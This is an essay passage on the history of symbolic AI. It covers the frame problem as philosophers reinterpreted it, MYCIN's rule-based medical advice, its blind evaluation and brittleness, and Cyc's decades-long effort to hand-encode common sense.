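By then, philosophers were using the same name for a different problem. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly true as it acts. In 1983, Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate after an action. Lormand considers such questions only superficially related to the original difficulty (*Frame Problem*, 1998), and Sperber and Wilson call Fodor's version the "loosest and grandest" of the reinterpretations (*Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, 1996). The two problems are distinct because a successor-state axiom lets a program work out the block's colour after any action but does not help it decide whether the colour is worth working out.

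In Shanahan's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. It has to update its record of the cup's location, but not of the teapot's location or the room temperature. If a spoon was in the cup, it has to update the spoon's location as well. A simple robot can check every stored fact, but one with as much knowledge as a person could not do that every time it moved an arm. Fodor called the question of how much checking is enough "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Most symbolic programs update only the facts that an action directly concerns, a policy that McDermott named "sleeping dog". The policy is fast, but it may leave the spoon recorded as still in the cupboard.

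Which facts are relevant for the robot to check depends on its task. When it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but when it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. A builder could write rules about what is relevant to each task, but the robot would then have to recognize which task or context it was in. Here the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus foresaw an endless regress of contexts. Fodor added that no fact can be excluded in advance, just as a scientist testing a theory may find evidence in an unexpected place. Fast retrieval does not remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to think of searching for that pair.

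One reply is that Fodor asks too much. People also overlook consequences even when they have all the information they need, as novice chess players often do. According to theories of bounded rationality, it can be reasonable to stop thinking after a limited effort and accept some mistakes. A robot that sometimes forgets the spoon would then be no less rational than its owner. In *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, Deise (2008) similarly argues that Fodor relies on a standard of rationality that nothing could satisfy.

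Fodor answered that a builder cannot learn from human limitations where to put the robot's limit. To restrict the robot to a manageable set of facts, someone must decide which facts to include, which raises the question of relevance again. In an earlier version of the encyclopedia article, Shanahan argued that this answer missed the point, because a limit on computing time does not rule out considering any particular fact. In the 2016 revision, he presented Fodor's answer as a real objection.

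The revised view is more convincing. If a robot has one second to think and a million facts to choose from, its success depends on which facts it considers first. Bounded rationality explains why an occasional mistake is forgivable, but not why people so often think of the spoon in time. Fodor's argument shows that true sentences and valid rules are not enough and that something else has to direct attention, but it does not prove that no computer could think of the spoon in time.

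### Fridgeons and grue

Fodor also questioned the law of inertia, which is usually justified on the grounds that most actions leave most things unchanged. He asked which properties should count, and invented one to show why the choice matters. A particle anywhere in the universe is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is running. Switching on the fridge therefore turns every particle into a fridgeon, and if the ontology includes fridgeons, that one action changes an astronomical number of facts.

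The logic can handle this with one successor-state axiom, which states that switching on the fridge makes everything a fridgeon and that switching it off reverses this. The problem is justifying the assumption that most properties persist, because whether they do depends on which properties we list. Gemes notes that for any property we expect to persist, we can define another that we expect to change, so there are at least as many of the second kind.

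The argument resembles one that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1954 about learning from experience. It uses two invented words whose meanings depend on a future moment, such as midnight tonight. Until then, green things are "grue" and blue things are "bleen"; afterwards, the two words swap colors. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but the first statement implies that emeralds will be blue tomorrow.

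Suppose someone paints the block green this evening and nobody touches it again. A robot that records the block as green and applies the law of inertia predicts that it will be green tomorrow. If the robot instead records it as grue (green before midnight and blue afterwards), it predicts by the same law that the block will be blue, even though both records are true this evening. White explains in *The Frame Problem and the Semantics of Classical Proofs* that rejecting grue because its definition mentions midnight begs the question. Someone who started with grue and bleen (blue before midnight and green afterwards) would have to define green as "grue before midnight and bleen afterwards", so for that person green is the property with an arbitrary date in its definition.

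White also proved that in simple cases, a builder who chooses suitable basic properties can make the formal method of circumscription produce any outcome consistent with the axioms and the stated effects of the actions. Logic alone cannot guide that choice, so the builder has to rely on facts about how the world behaves.

The technical solutions work because no engineer would type in fridgeons or grue, but less exotic choices raise the same issue. Suppose a robot is in a room with 200 objects. If the builder measures positions from a corner of the room, a step by the robot changes only its own position. If the builder measures them from the robot, the same step changes the positions of all 200 objects. Both descriptions are accurate, but the law of inertia is a good guide only under the first. Similarly, "the cup is on the table" tends to stay true if nobody does anything, whereas "the coffee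 is hot" does not.

Fodor's argument leaves the solution to the logical problem intact, but shows that it relies on the builder having already chosen properties that persist. The argument doesn't show that a person has to make that choice, since a system might learn suitable categories. Observation alone would not be enough, though, because everything observed before midnight fits grue as well as green. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that this dependence on language is a problem for any account of inference from evidence, whether or not it uses formal logic. A learning system therefore needs some tendency to favour green over grue before it sees any data.

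## MYCIN and the brittleness of expert systems

McCarthy and the other logicians used boats and blocks as small test cases for methods that were supposed to work on any subject. In the 1970s, other researchers built programs called expert systems, each for one narrow subject. They asked specialists how they made decisions in that subject and wrote the answers as rules. One of the best-known expert systems is MYCIN, which physicians and computer scientists at Stanford began developing in 1972. It advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

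### From a diagnosis back to a question

One of the rules in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978) amounts to this:

```
IF    the organism is gram-negative, and
      it is rod-shaped, and
      it is anaerobic
THEN  it is Bacteroides (0.6)
```

Gram-negative bacteria do not hold a certain dye, and anaerobic bacteria grow without oxygen. MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules and a list of 120 organisms that could be causing an infection. Specialists in infectious disease supplied its terms, so there was no risk of a contrived predicate like "grue."

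MYCIN started from a goal and worked back to the facts, a method known as backward chaining, whereas the program about the cup on the table could start from its facts and derive whatever followed. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism from a patient's blood. MYCIN retrieves every rule whose conclusion concerns an organism's identity, including the rule above. The first condition of that rule is about the dye, so finding the result of the dye test becomes a new goal. MYCIN tries any rules that could settle it in the same way, and if there are none, it asks the doctor. If the answer is "negative", it moves on to the shape, and if the organism turns out to be round, it drops the rule. It also drops the rule if the doctor doesn't know.

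A doctor could type WHY to see the reason for a question. In one of van Melle's examples, MYCIN asks whether a blood culture contains added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. At the first WHY, MYCIN answers that this helps determine whether the organism is a contaminant. At the second, it answers that contamination bears on whether the organism is causing significant disease, and at the third, that this bears on which organisms need treatment. Each answer gives the rule one step further up the chain. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. At the end of a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man, MYCIN lists four organisms that might be in his blood and recommends gentamicin, a single drug that covers all four.

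These explanations made MYCIN much easier to read than most programs, but they went no deeper than the rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), the closing chapter of the project's own book, reports that the rules were a poor basis for teaching students because they left out many of the causal steps between a finding and a conclusion. The wording of the rules could also mislead. For example, MYCIN asked whether the dose of an earlier drug was "adequate". *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, acknowledges that the program relied on the doctor and the rule's author meaning the same thing by that word.

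### Adding up the evidence

The 0.6 in the rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN multiplied it by the certainty of the weakest condition. If the doctor was sure about the dye and the shape but only 0.5 certain that the organism was anaerobic, the rule contributed 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

When two rules bore on the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their contributions, X and Y, with one of these formulas:

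```
Both positive:    X + Y(1 − X)
Opposite signs:   (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))
```

If one rule supports Bacteroides with a certainty of 0.6 and another with 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The first rule leaves 0.4 of doubt and the second removes half of it. If a third rule counts against Bacteroides with −0.4, the total falls to (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67. MYCIN combined all the evidence this way before deciding which organisms to treat, so it had few firm conclusions to withdraw and mostly avoided the problem that led McCarthy to develop circumscription.

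MYCIN's formula for positive evidence counts each rule as new evidence, so ten rules worth only 0.2 each add up to 0.89, even if they all restate the same symptom. The builders dealt with this by hand, for example by putting related findings into a single rule. They had also tried to define a certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, so evidence that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 would have a factor of 0.5. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that this definition is inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used.

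In practice, the certainty factors reflected more than likelihood. Rules for burned patients gave extra weight to Pseudomonas, partly because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that the theoretical justification for the factors was flawed, but argues that this hardly mattered, because MYCIN had to pick out a group of organisms worth treating, not rank them precisely, and small changes in the factors did not disrupt its decisions. That defence is reasonable for a program with this job, provided its prescriptions were good.

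### A blind test

Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested MYCIN's prescriptions in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the program. For the new one, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections, with no more than three viral ones.

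MYCIN received only the information in a written summary of each case. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student worked from the same summaries. They could consult any textbooks and had no time limit. The treatment the hospital had actually given was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or was a sound alternative.

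| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted it, out of 10 | Cases in which it missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

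MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so it is safer to conclude that it was as good as the specialists than that it was better. The evaluators also disagreed with one another, which helps explain why MYCIN scored only 65%. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

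One of MYCIN's advantages was its thoroughness. In a case of tuberculous meningitis, five of the ten prescribers failed to cover the cause. Yu and colleagues mention that a week of headaches before admission can be a subtle clue to that disease, and once someone had entered a rule for such a clue, MYCIN applied it consistently. It also prescribed fairly few drugs. The hospital's doctors had covered every treatable cause too, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

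However, all ten patients had meningitis, and MYCIN worked from case summaries that people had prepared, so the study did not test whether it could pick out the relevant patients or facts.

### Two weeks of tetracycline

A few years later, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) described what happens if a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the course ended.

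McCarthy's description of the program's ontology helps explain the mistake. MYCIN had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. He added that even patients were not really in it, although the program did store facts under labels such as PATIENT-298, including whether the patient had burns. But MYCIN handled one patient per consultation and never compared patients, so it would have been hard to modify it to learn from its cases.

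More importantly for the cholera patient, MYCIN's facts described a single moment, and it had no category for a person whose condition changes over time. Its rules went straight from findings to a recommended treatment, and it could not answer questions such as what would happen if the doctor gave penicillin. Its builders thus avoided the frame problem by leaving out change. Adding the situation calculus would not have fully solved the problem. McCarthy pointed out that the antibiotic kills the bacteria while the patient is losing fluid, and that the methods he knew of did not cover simultaneous events.

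MYCIN was a program for blood infections and meningitis, so this test was arguably unfair, but nothing in the consultation told the user that the case was outside its subject. The opening instructions read, "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection." The user had to decide whether the patient might have an infection and whether it was a kind MYCIN covered. McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" both because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and because they usually did not detect when a case was beyond their limits.

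MYCIN sometimes failed visibly. The bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease was understood only after MYCIN was finished, and when a user entered a bacterium that was not on its list, the program displayed "unrecognized response". A doctor could see that something was wrong and look elsewhere. Cholera was more dangerous because the program had the word and so produced an ordinary-looking prescription. MYCIN also accepted amniotic fluid as the source of a sample from a male patient, which McCarthy entered in what the builders called a malicious test. Both terms were in the ontology, and no rule prevented a user from combining them.

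McCarthy still wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, as long as the user had some. A member of his audience proposed that at least two of the three (program, physician and patient) needed common sense. McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any. MYCIN never went into routine use, mainly for practical reasons. The computers that could run it were expensive, it covered too few diseases, and few doctors wanted to type answers to 50 questions when they could phone a colleague.

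### Getting the knowledge in

Covering more diseases meant writing more rules, which was slow. A specialist would explain a piece of medical knowledge in English, and a programmer, or "knowledge engineer", would convert it into a rule. They would then run the program on a case, find that the rule was too general, and revise it. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975, all for blood infections, and most of the 300 or so that followed were for meningitis. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls this process "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems", and it became known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

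MYCIN's builders looked for easier ways to add knowledge to the program. They wrote tools that would let specialists enter rules themselves, but found that complex subjects still required an engineer. They considered having the program read journal articles, but decided that simplifying the articles for it would take as much thought as writing the rules. Learning rules from cases was difficult because when a long chain of rules led to a wrong conclusion, someone had to work out which rule was at fault. If the project hired more specialists, they might divide up the subject using different concepts. The project had no method for reconciling these, so it put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the knowledge base consistent.

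Rules also had to stay correct after they were written. The usual example is XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to check customers' computer orders, add missing parts such as cables, and work out how everything should fit together. It is generally credited with saving the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Its subject was unusually convenient, because Digital designed most of the parts and could look up their specifications. Even so, engineers had to keep revising its thousands of rules because the products kept changing.

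In 1985, Lenat and two colleagues named brittleness and knowledge acquisition as the main obstacles to building large programs, and proposed to overcome both by first giving a program common sense.

### What the engineers counted as knowledge

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe thought that some of the trouble began in the interviews. She observed and questioned knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. According to Roy's summary in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, she found that they regarded knowledge as something straightforward that an expert has and a novice lacks. They assumed that it consisted of formal rules, was stored in the expert's head, and applied equally well anywhere.

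That view affected what went into the programs. The engineers asked experts what they did but did not watch them do it, so they recorded only what the experts were aware of and thought worth mentioning. They often treated a single expert as representative of a whole field. They left out social knowledge, common sense, and anything held in a workplace's routines rather than in one person's mind. The engineers said that a system would "fall off the knowledge cliff" when it reached the edge of its subject. They considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe argued that their own unspoken assumptions also contributed to it.

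Forsythe's account fits the cholera case well. Every doctor knows that a patient with severe diarrhoea needs fluids, so a specialist interviewed about antibiotics might not mention it. Roy objects that the rules themselves may have been more to blame than the engineers' beliefs. People who can store knowledge only as if-then rules will tend to look for knowledge in that form. The two explanations are compatible, and observing more hospital wards would not have helped much if the engineers had no way to write down what they saw.

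In 1984, nine years before Forsythe's article on how engineers construct knowledge, MYCIN's builders gave a different explanation for what was missing, which was that they had deliberately chosen a narrow task. *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends this kind of program only for problems with a small, closed vocabulary, a fixed list of possible answers, and a scope limited enough to finish the knowledge base in a reasonable time. The builders attribute much of MYCIN's success to having picked such a problem, and the blind test supports them. They also knew that their data and rules would be incomplete and that their concepts might be wrong for the task.

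But a deliberate boundary is useful only if someone notices when a case crosses it. A rule that rejected infections outside the blood and the membranes around the brain would have been easy to write, and would have caught the cholera case. It would not have helped a patient with an ordinary blood infection who was also bleeding heavily from an injury. Doctors could only answer MYCIN's usual questions, so they would have had no way to report the bleeding.

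## Cyc: forty years of writing down common sense

MYCIN's builders picked a subject small enough to finish, but Douglas Lenat wanted to write down what every such program leaves out, for all subjects. He had first built programs that were meant to learn for themselves. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It reached the concept of prime numbers, then stopped finding interesting concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb and helped Lenat win a space-battle game tournament two years in a row, but it eventually stopped making discoveries too. Lenat concluded that people avoid this problem because they know about so many things that they can always borrow an idea from another subject.

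According to *The Know-It-All Machine* (Thompson, 2001), Lenat had decided by 1983 that somebody would have to write out common knowledge fact by fact. He expected this to take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, and put his chances of success at 10 to 20 percent. American companies had formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas, in response to a Japanese state computing programme, and the consortium hired him to try. The project, Cyc, began in 1984.

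In the 1985 plan, Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd explained why they expected common sense to cure both brittleness and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. When expert rules fail, people fall back on more general knowledge or on an analogy. A doctor who is stuck might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it. People also usually learn a new thing as a variation on something they already know, so the more a program contained, the easier it would be to add more. Lenat often compared this to priming a pump. People would enter the first part by hand, then the program would learn the rest by reading, and eventually it would run its own experiments.

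### What the encyclopedia leaves out

The plan was to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia in roughly a decade. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles of some 400 kinds. Researchers would encode one article of each kind, and lightly trained staff would then copy and edit those to make the others. Most articles were a single paragraph, and the planners assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day, which comes to about 150 person-years.

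The trial articles showed how much knowledge readers need to understand an encyclopedia. One had three sentences about coke, the fuel made from coal. To follow it, a reader must already know that half a piece of coke is still coke, that people group fuels by what they do and not by how they look, and that nobody would go on turning coal into coke unless the coke were worth more than the coal. Another test used two sentences, one stating that Napoleon died on St. Helena and the other that Wellington was saddened. Together they imply that Wellington was alive and had heard the news. To explain why he would have heard, the builders wrote down that people publicize what happens to the famous. To explain why anyone would pass the news on, they ended up drawing a tree of human motives, with the preservation of the species, self-preservation and emotional well-being at the top. By 1990 they had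 stopped encoding the contents of encyclopedias and were concentrating on what readers need to know beforehand.

Even a stated fact could be hard to enter. The builders found six meanings in the sentence "Grebes have small wings". The wings might be small next to a metre rule, small for an aquatic bird, or small compared with the grebe's other parts. In the article, it meant that a grebe's wings are smaller in proportion to its body than those of a typical aquatic bird. The builders gave Cyc a separate relation for each meaning, and, as with MYCIN, a person sorted out which one applied before the program started.

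### The forecasts

Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) collects the figures that Lenat and his company, Cycorp, gave over the years. An assertion is a single fact or rule in the knowledge base.

| Year | Reported state | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | First articles under way | The encyclopedia in about a decade, for 150 person-years |
| 1990 | 1 million assertions | Enough knowledge by 1995 to start learning by reading |
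| 1995 | 1 million assertions, re-entered in a new language | Learning on its own within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 100 million by 2007, as much as a typical person knows |
| 2015 | 15 million assertions | The pump 95% primed |
| By 2025 | About 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million | |

Lenat predicted the labour better than this table suggests. In 1986 he raised his estimate to at least 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that, which turned out to be about right. *WordNet vs Ontology* (Sowa, 2014) puts the first 25 years at $100 million and 1,000 person-years. But the program never took over the work from people. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Lenat spoke of its "doneness" and said that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge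 for particular industries. By the standard of the original plan, though, Cyc was not done, because it still could not learn by reading.

The number of assertions is also a poor guide to how much common sense Cyc contains. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes nearly all of the tens of millions of assertions as general rules of thumb that people wrote by hand. Two thousand person-years are about four million working hours, so the staff would have written seven or eight assertions an hour. The project's early estimate was 80 minutes per rule, including testing. Either the staff became ten times faster or most of the entries are much simpler than the paper suggests. Liu found that the cost per assertion fell from about $5 to $0.70 around 2015, when commercial work took over, and suspects that business rules already on paper are easier to enter than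 common sense.

### How Cyc describes a situation

Cyc began with "frames", which are forms with slots to fill in, much like database records. By the late 1980s, its builders had moved to CycL, a logical language expressive enough for statements about other statements, such as what one government hopes another believes. Two of its basic relations are *isa*, which puts a thing in a category, and *genls*, which puts one category inside another:

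```
(isa Dobbin Horse)
(genls Horse Animal)
```

If Cyc also has a rule that animals have heads, it can infer that Dobbin has one. This is called inheritance, and it saves a lot of typing. Lenat and Marcus give the example of telling a moose from a mouse. With 10,000 kinds of living thing, someone might have to declare about 50 million pairs distinct. The builders instead entered the biologists' family tree and a single rule that nothing belongs to two groups unless one contains the other.

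Cycorp's staff, who called themselves ontologists, looked for missing knowledge in ordinary sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". So Cyc needed to contain the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The ontologists then tried to state each fact as generally as possible. For example, "different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The rule could not be made much more general, because different objects can share owners and prices.

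Events needed different treatment. Suppose a builder writes Gives(John, Mary, Book1) and then learns that it happened in August. The relation has three places, and none of them is for a date. A fourth place would help until somebody mentioned the library. Cyc instead treats the giving as a thing in its own right, an idea that it took from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In simplified notation:

```
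(isa Event1 Giving)
(giver Event1 John)
(receiver Event1 Mary)
(gift Event1 Book1)
(month Event1 August)
```

Anyone can now add the library, or John's mood, without changing the earlier lines. McCarthy had wanted programs to accept such additions, and in this respect Cyc's design clearly works.

Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default. When two defaults conflict, Cyc collects the arguments on each side and usually ranks the more specific ones higher. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in this example most people in Vitoria speak Basque at home, so Cyc concludes that Fred probably does too.

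### Microtheories

A knowledge base about everything will contain statements that contradict each other. There are no Jedi, but there are several in *Star Wars*. Cyc therefore divides its assertions into contexts, which its builders called microtheories. Statements have to be consistent within a microtheory but not across all of them:

```
(ist StarWarsMt (isa Luke Jedi))
(ist RealWorldMt (not (exists ?x (isa ?x Jedi))))
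```

In Cyc, the relation *ist* means "is true in" and links an assertion to a microtheory, the context in which it holds. A microtheory can belong to a more general one and inherit its contents. Assertions in a microtheory for 2023 can leave out the year. When a new assertion contradicts an old one, the conflict prompts the ontologist to ask what each assumed and to file them under different years or countries.

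The arrangement matters because in classical logic a single contradiction is enough to prove anything. Suppose A and not-A are both true, and let W be any other statement. Since A is true, "A or W" is true. Since A is also false, W must be true. Copeland (1997), in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, doubted that Cyc could confine a contradiction to one context, because its whole purpose was to use knowledge from one subject in another. A system that carries conclusions between contexts can also carry mistakes. The warning has some force, although Cyc does not draw every conclusion that classical logic allows, and it can handle conflicting arguments by ranking them.

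Microtheories also moved some of the difficulty to the person entering the knowledge. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran studied ResearchCyc, a version for academics, in 2010. Liu quotes their finding that even an experienced ontologist could easily need several minutes to choose the right microtheory. There were more than 20,000, some of them 50 levels down the hierarchy. Choosing one could take as long as writing a simple fact.

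Copeland also examined Cyc's answer to the Yale shooting problem, in which a program cannot determine whether the shot kills Fred or the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait. Ramanathan Guha, one of Cyc's developers, proposed choosing the outcome with the fewest changes that lack a known kind of cause. Cyc's knowledge base includes the fact that being shot can kill people, so Fred's death has a known kind of cause, while the unloading seems to have none. But Copeland points out that everybody also knows you can unload a gun by taking the bullets out. Once that fact is in the knowledge base, the unloading has a known kind of cause too, and the method can no longer choose between the two outcomes. Guha's method gave the right answer only while Cyc lacked a piece of common sense, which is awkward because the project tried to fix most errors by adding more.

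### The melted statue

Thompson's article also describes a mistake from Cyc's early years. Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. The builders had entered a rule that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and Cyc applied it to the statue as well.

One can reproduce the error with a single rule. Let Is(x, k, s) mean that x is a thing of kind k in situation s:

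```
∀x ∀k ∀s (Is(x, Bronze, s) ∧ Is(x, k, s)
          → Is(x, k, result(melt(x), s)))
```

In words, when a bronze thing melts, it stays whatever kind of thing it was. The rule is right if k is Bronze but wrong if k is Statue, because a melted statue is no longer a statue. The builder was thinking about a material and wrote a rule that also covers objects made of it.

What the rule lacks is the distinction between stuff and things. Lenat (1995) has a good illustration of it. Divide a lump of peanut butter and you get two smaller lumps of it, but sawing a table down the middle does not give you two tables. The builders had noticed the same thing about coke in 1985. Suppose they now restrict the rule to kinds of stuff:

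```
∀x ∀k ∀s (Is(x, k, s) ∧ Stuff(k)
          → Is(x, k, result(melt(x), s)))
```

The rule no longer implies that the statue survives. But if the program also applies the law of inertia, it still concludes by default that the statue survives. To prevent that, somebody has to enter that melting destroys a thing's shape and that a statue needs its shape. The new rule also fails for ice. Half a lump of ice is ice, so ice counts as stuff, yet it does not remain ice when it melts. The builder needs a further distinction, between stuff that we define by what it is made of and stuff that we define partly by its state.

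Each mistake is easy to fix once someone has seen it. But nobody would have thought to enter the fact about statues in advance, and the program could not detect that its conclusion was silly.

Cyc officially defined a substance as the set of all its instances, so gold was the set of all gold rings, nuggets, teeth and so on. Copeland raised seven objections to this definition. One was that adding a member to a set produces a different set, but finding another nugget does not turn gold into a different substance. He also objected that the definition does not explain why a cheap alloy belt buckle would have been valuable had it been gold. "Every member of the set of gold things is valuable" implies nothing about the buckle, because the buckle is not in that set. Copeland expected such flaws to do little harm while the knowledge base was small but to disrupt it as it grew.

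### Does a bad top level only cost space?

Lenat thought that philosophers worried too much about an ontology's top-level categories. In 2022 he recalled visiting Tokyo in 1986 and seeing the ontology of a Japanese project with similar aims. It first divided things into those with souls and those without, and it put large trees in one group and small trees in the other. The Japanese system therefore needed two rules to say that trees have roots, while Cyc needed one. Lenat concluded that a poor choice at the top makes the knowledge base longer but does no other harm.

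He was nearly right about the trees, since an ontologist can still enter every fact about them by entering it twice. But the extra length may not stay small. If a builder makes ten pointless divisions that all cut across one another, a single rule could need 1,024 versions. Such divisions also make rules harder to generalize. Cycorp gave its ontologists a tool that helped them move a new rule up the hierarchy until it became too broad. In the Japanese ontology, a rule about an oak could never be extended to saplings that way, because the lowest category containing both would be the one that contains everything.

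Lenat's argument holds for an ontology that divides the world too finely, because repetition makes up for separating two things that belong together, as the Japanese builders did. It fails for one that divides the world too coarsely. The rule about bronze treated two different things as one, which led Cyc to a false conclusion about the statue, and no amount of extra text can correct that until somebody draws the distinction. A longer knowledge base doesn't answer Copeland's question about the buckle either. A builder cannot tell in advance which distinctions a program will need.

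### Eleven hundred reasoners

Cyc's first inference engine ran if-then rules, as MYCIN's did. CycL brought a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any statement in the language. Lenat and Marcus show how it would infer that a parent who sees a daughter take her first step is smiling. The prover assumes that the parent is not smiling, then combines this with rules such as that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that the achievements of those we love make us happy, and that happy people smile. After half a dozen or so steps, it reaches a contradiction, so the assumption must be false. Although the logic is sound, the rules are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument and not a proof. They say Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were 99% reliable and the steps were independent, every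 step in such an argument would hold only about 37% of the time.

The immediate problem was that the prover, with millions of assertions to choose from, took far too long. Cyc's builders responded by storing everything both as a readable statement in CycL and in whatever form let a special-purpose program process it quickly. For instance, to decide whether Austin is in the Milky Way, the prover would have to follow a long chain from city to state to country and outward. A special reasoner works out all such chains ahead of time and looks up the answer. Other reasoners balance chemical equations or apply the quadratic formula. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. They work on a problem in turn, each doing the part that suits it, until they solve it or time runs out.

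The general prover remained as a last resort. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat admitted that it had stopped being useful even for that. The team noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row and had been failing this way for decades. They quietly turned it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

In Cyc, a true and relevant sentence may be of no use unless someone has also written a reasoner that can use it to reach the answer. Builders of symbolic programs had hoped that they would only have to add sentences. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the team would show its long chain of reasoning to human experts, ask how they avoided all those steps, and often turn the answer into a new reasoner. MYCIN's engineers had interviewed specialists to find out what they knew, and Cycorp's also had to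 ask how they thought.

Lenat and Marcus present the 1,100 reasoners as the solution to a problem that other symbolic systems avoided by using weaker languages. This is reasonable engineering, and people use shortcuts too, but it means nobody can tell from the size of the knowledge base how many questions Cyc can answer. A query that runs out of time fails visibly, which is better than prescribing for cholera with no sign of a problem, as MYCIN did.

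### What outsiders could measure

Very few people outside the company ever tested Cyc. In 1999, Paul Cohen and colleagues studied the first year of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams built large knowledge bases partly from existing ontologies. They looked at how much of what a team needed the existing ontologies already contained, and found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others and that several factors affected how much of it the teams used. Lenat's plan needed stronger support than this, because it relied on general knowledge making every later addition easier.

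In Project Halo, funded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, three teams, one of them from Cycorp, encoded 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus. Their systems then took an exam in which they had to answer questions the teams had not seen and explain the answers. According to the project's 2004 report, all three performed about as well as the median human candidate. This was a real achievement for hand-written knowledge, but it is little evidence for the value of common sense in particular, because the other two teams did it without Cyc's common-sense knowledge.

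Understanding English would have been a better test, since the original plan depended on it. Lenat often recommended puzzles called Winograd schemas. In one, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, and the reader has to say who "they" are. Changing "fear" to "advocate" changes the answer from the councillors to the demonstrators. Like the horse and barn example, the puzzle requires exactly the kind of knowledge that Cyc's ontologists wrote down. Liu found no published score for Cyc on these puzzles. Liu also searched for examples of Cycorp's software translating English into CycL and found four, all of them simple sentences. In a 2006 Cycorp report, one method of extracting facts from text produced sentences that human reviewers judged correct about half the time.

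Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that no one had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contains or can do. As a result, nobody outside Cycorp can say what share of everyday questions it gets right, whether the last ten million assertions improved that share, or how often it still makes mistakes like the one about the statue. Copeland predicted that bad categories would do more damage in a larger knowledge base, and Lenat predicted that they would not, but without those figures both predictions remain untested.

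*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed nature may be one reason its approach never spread. Cycorp began releasing OpenCyc, a small part of the knowledge base, in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017. ResearchCyc ended around 2019. Wolfram never managed to use Cyc, though he called it a "magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023).

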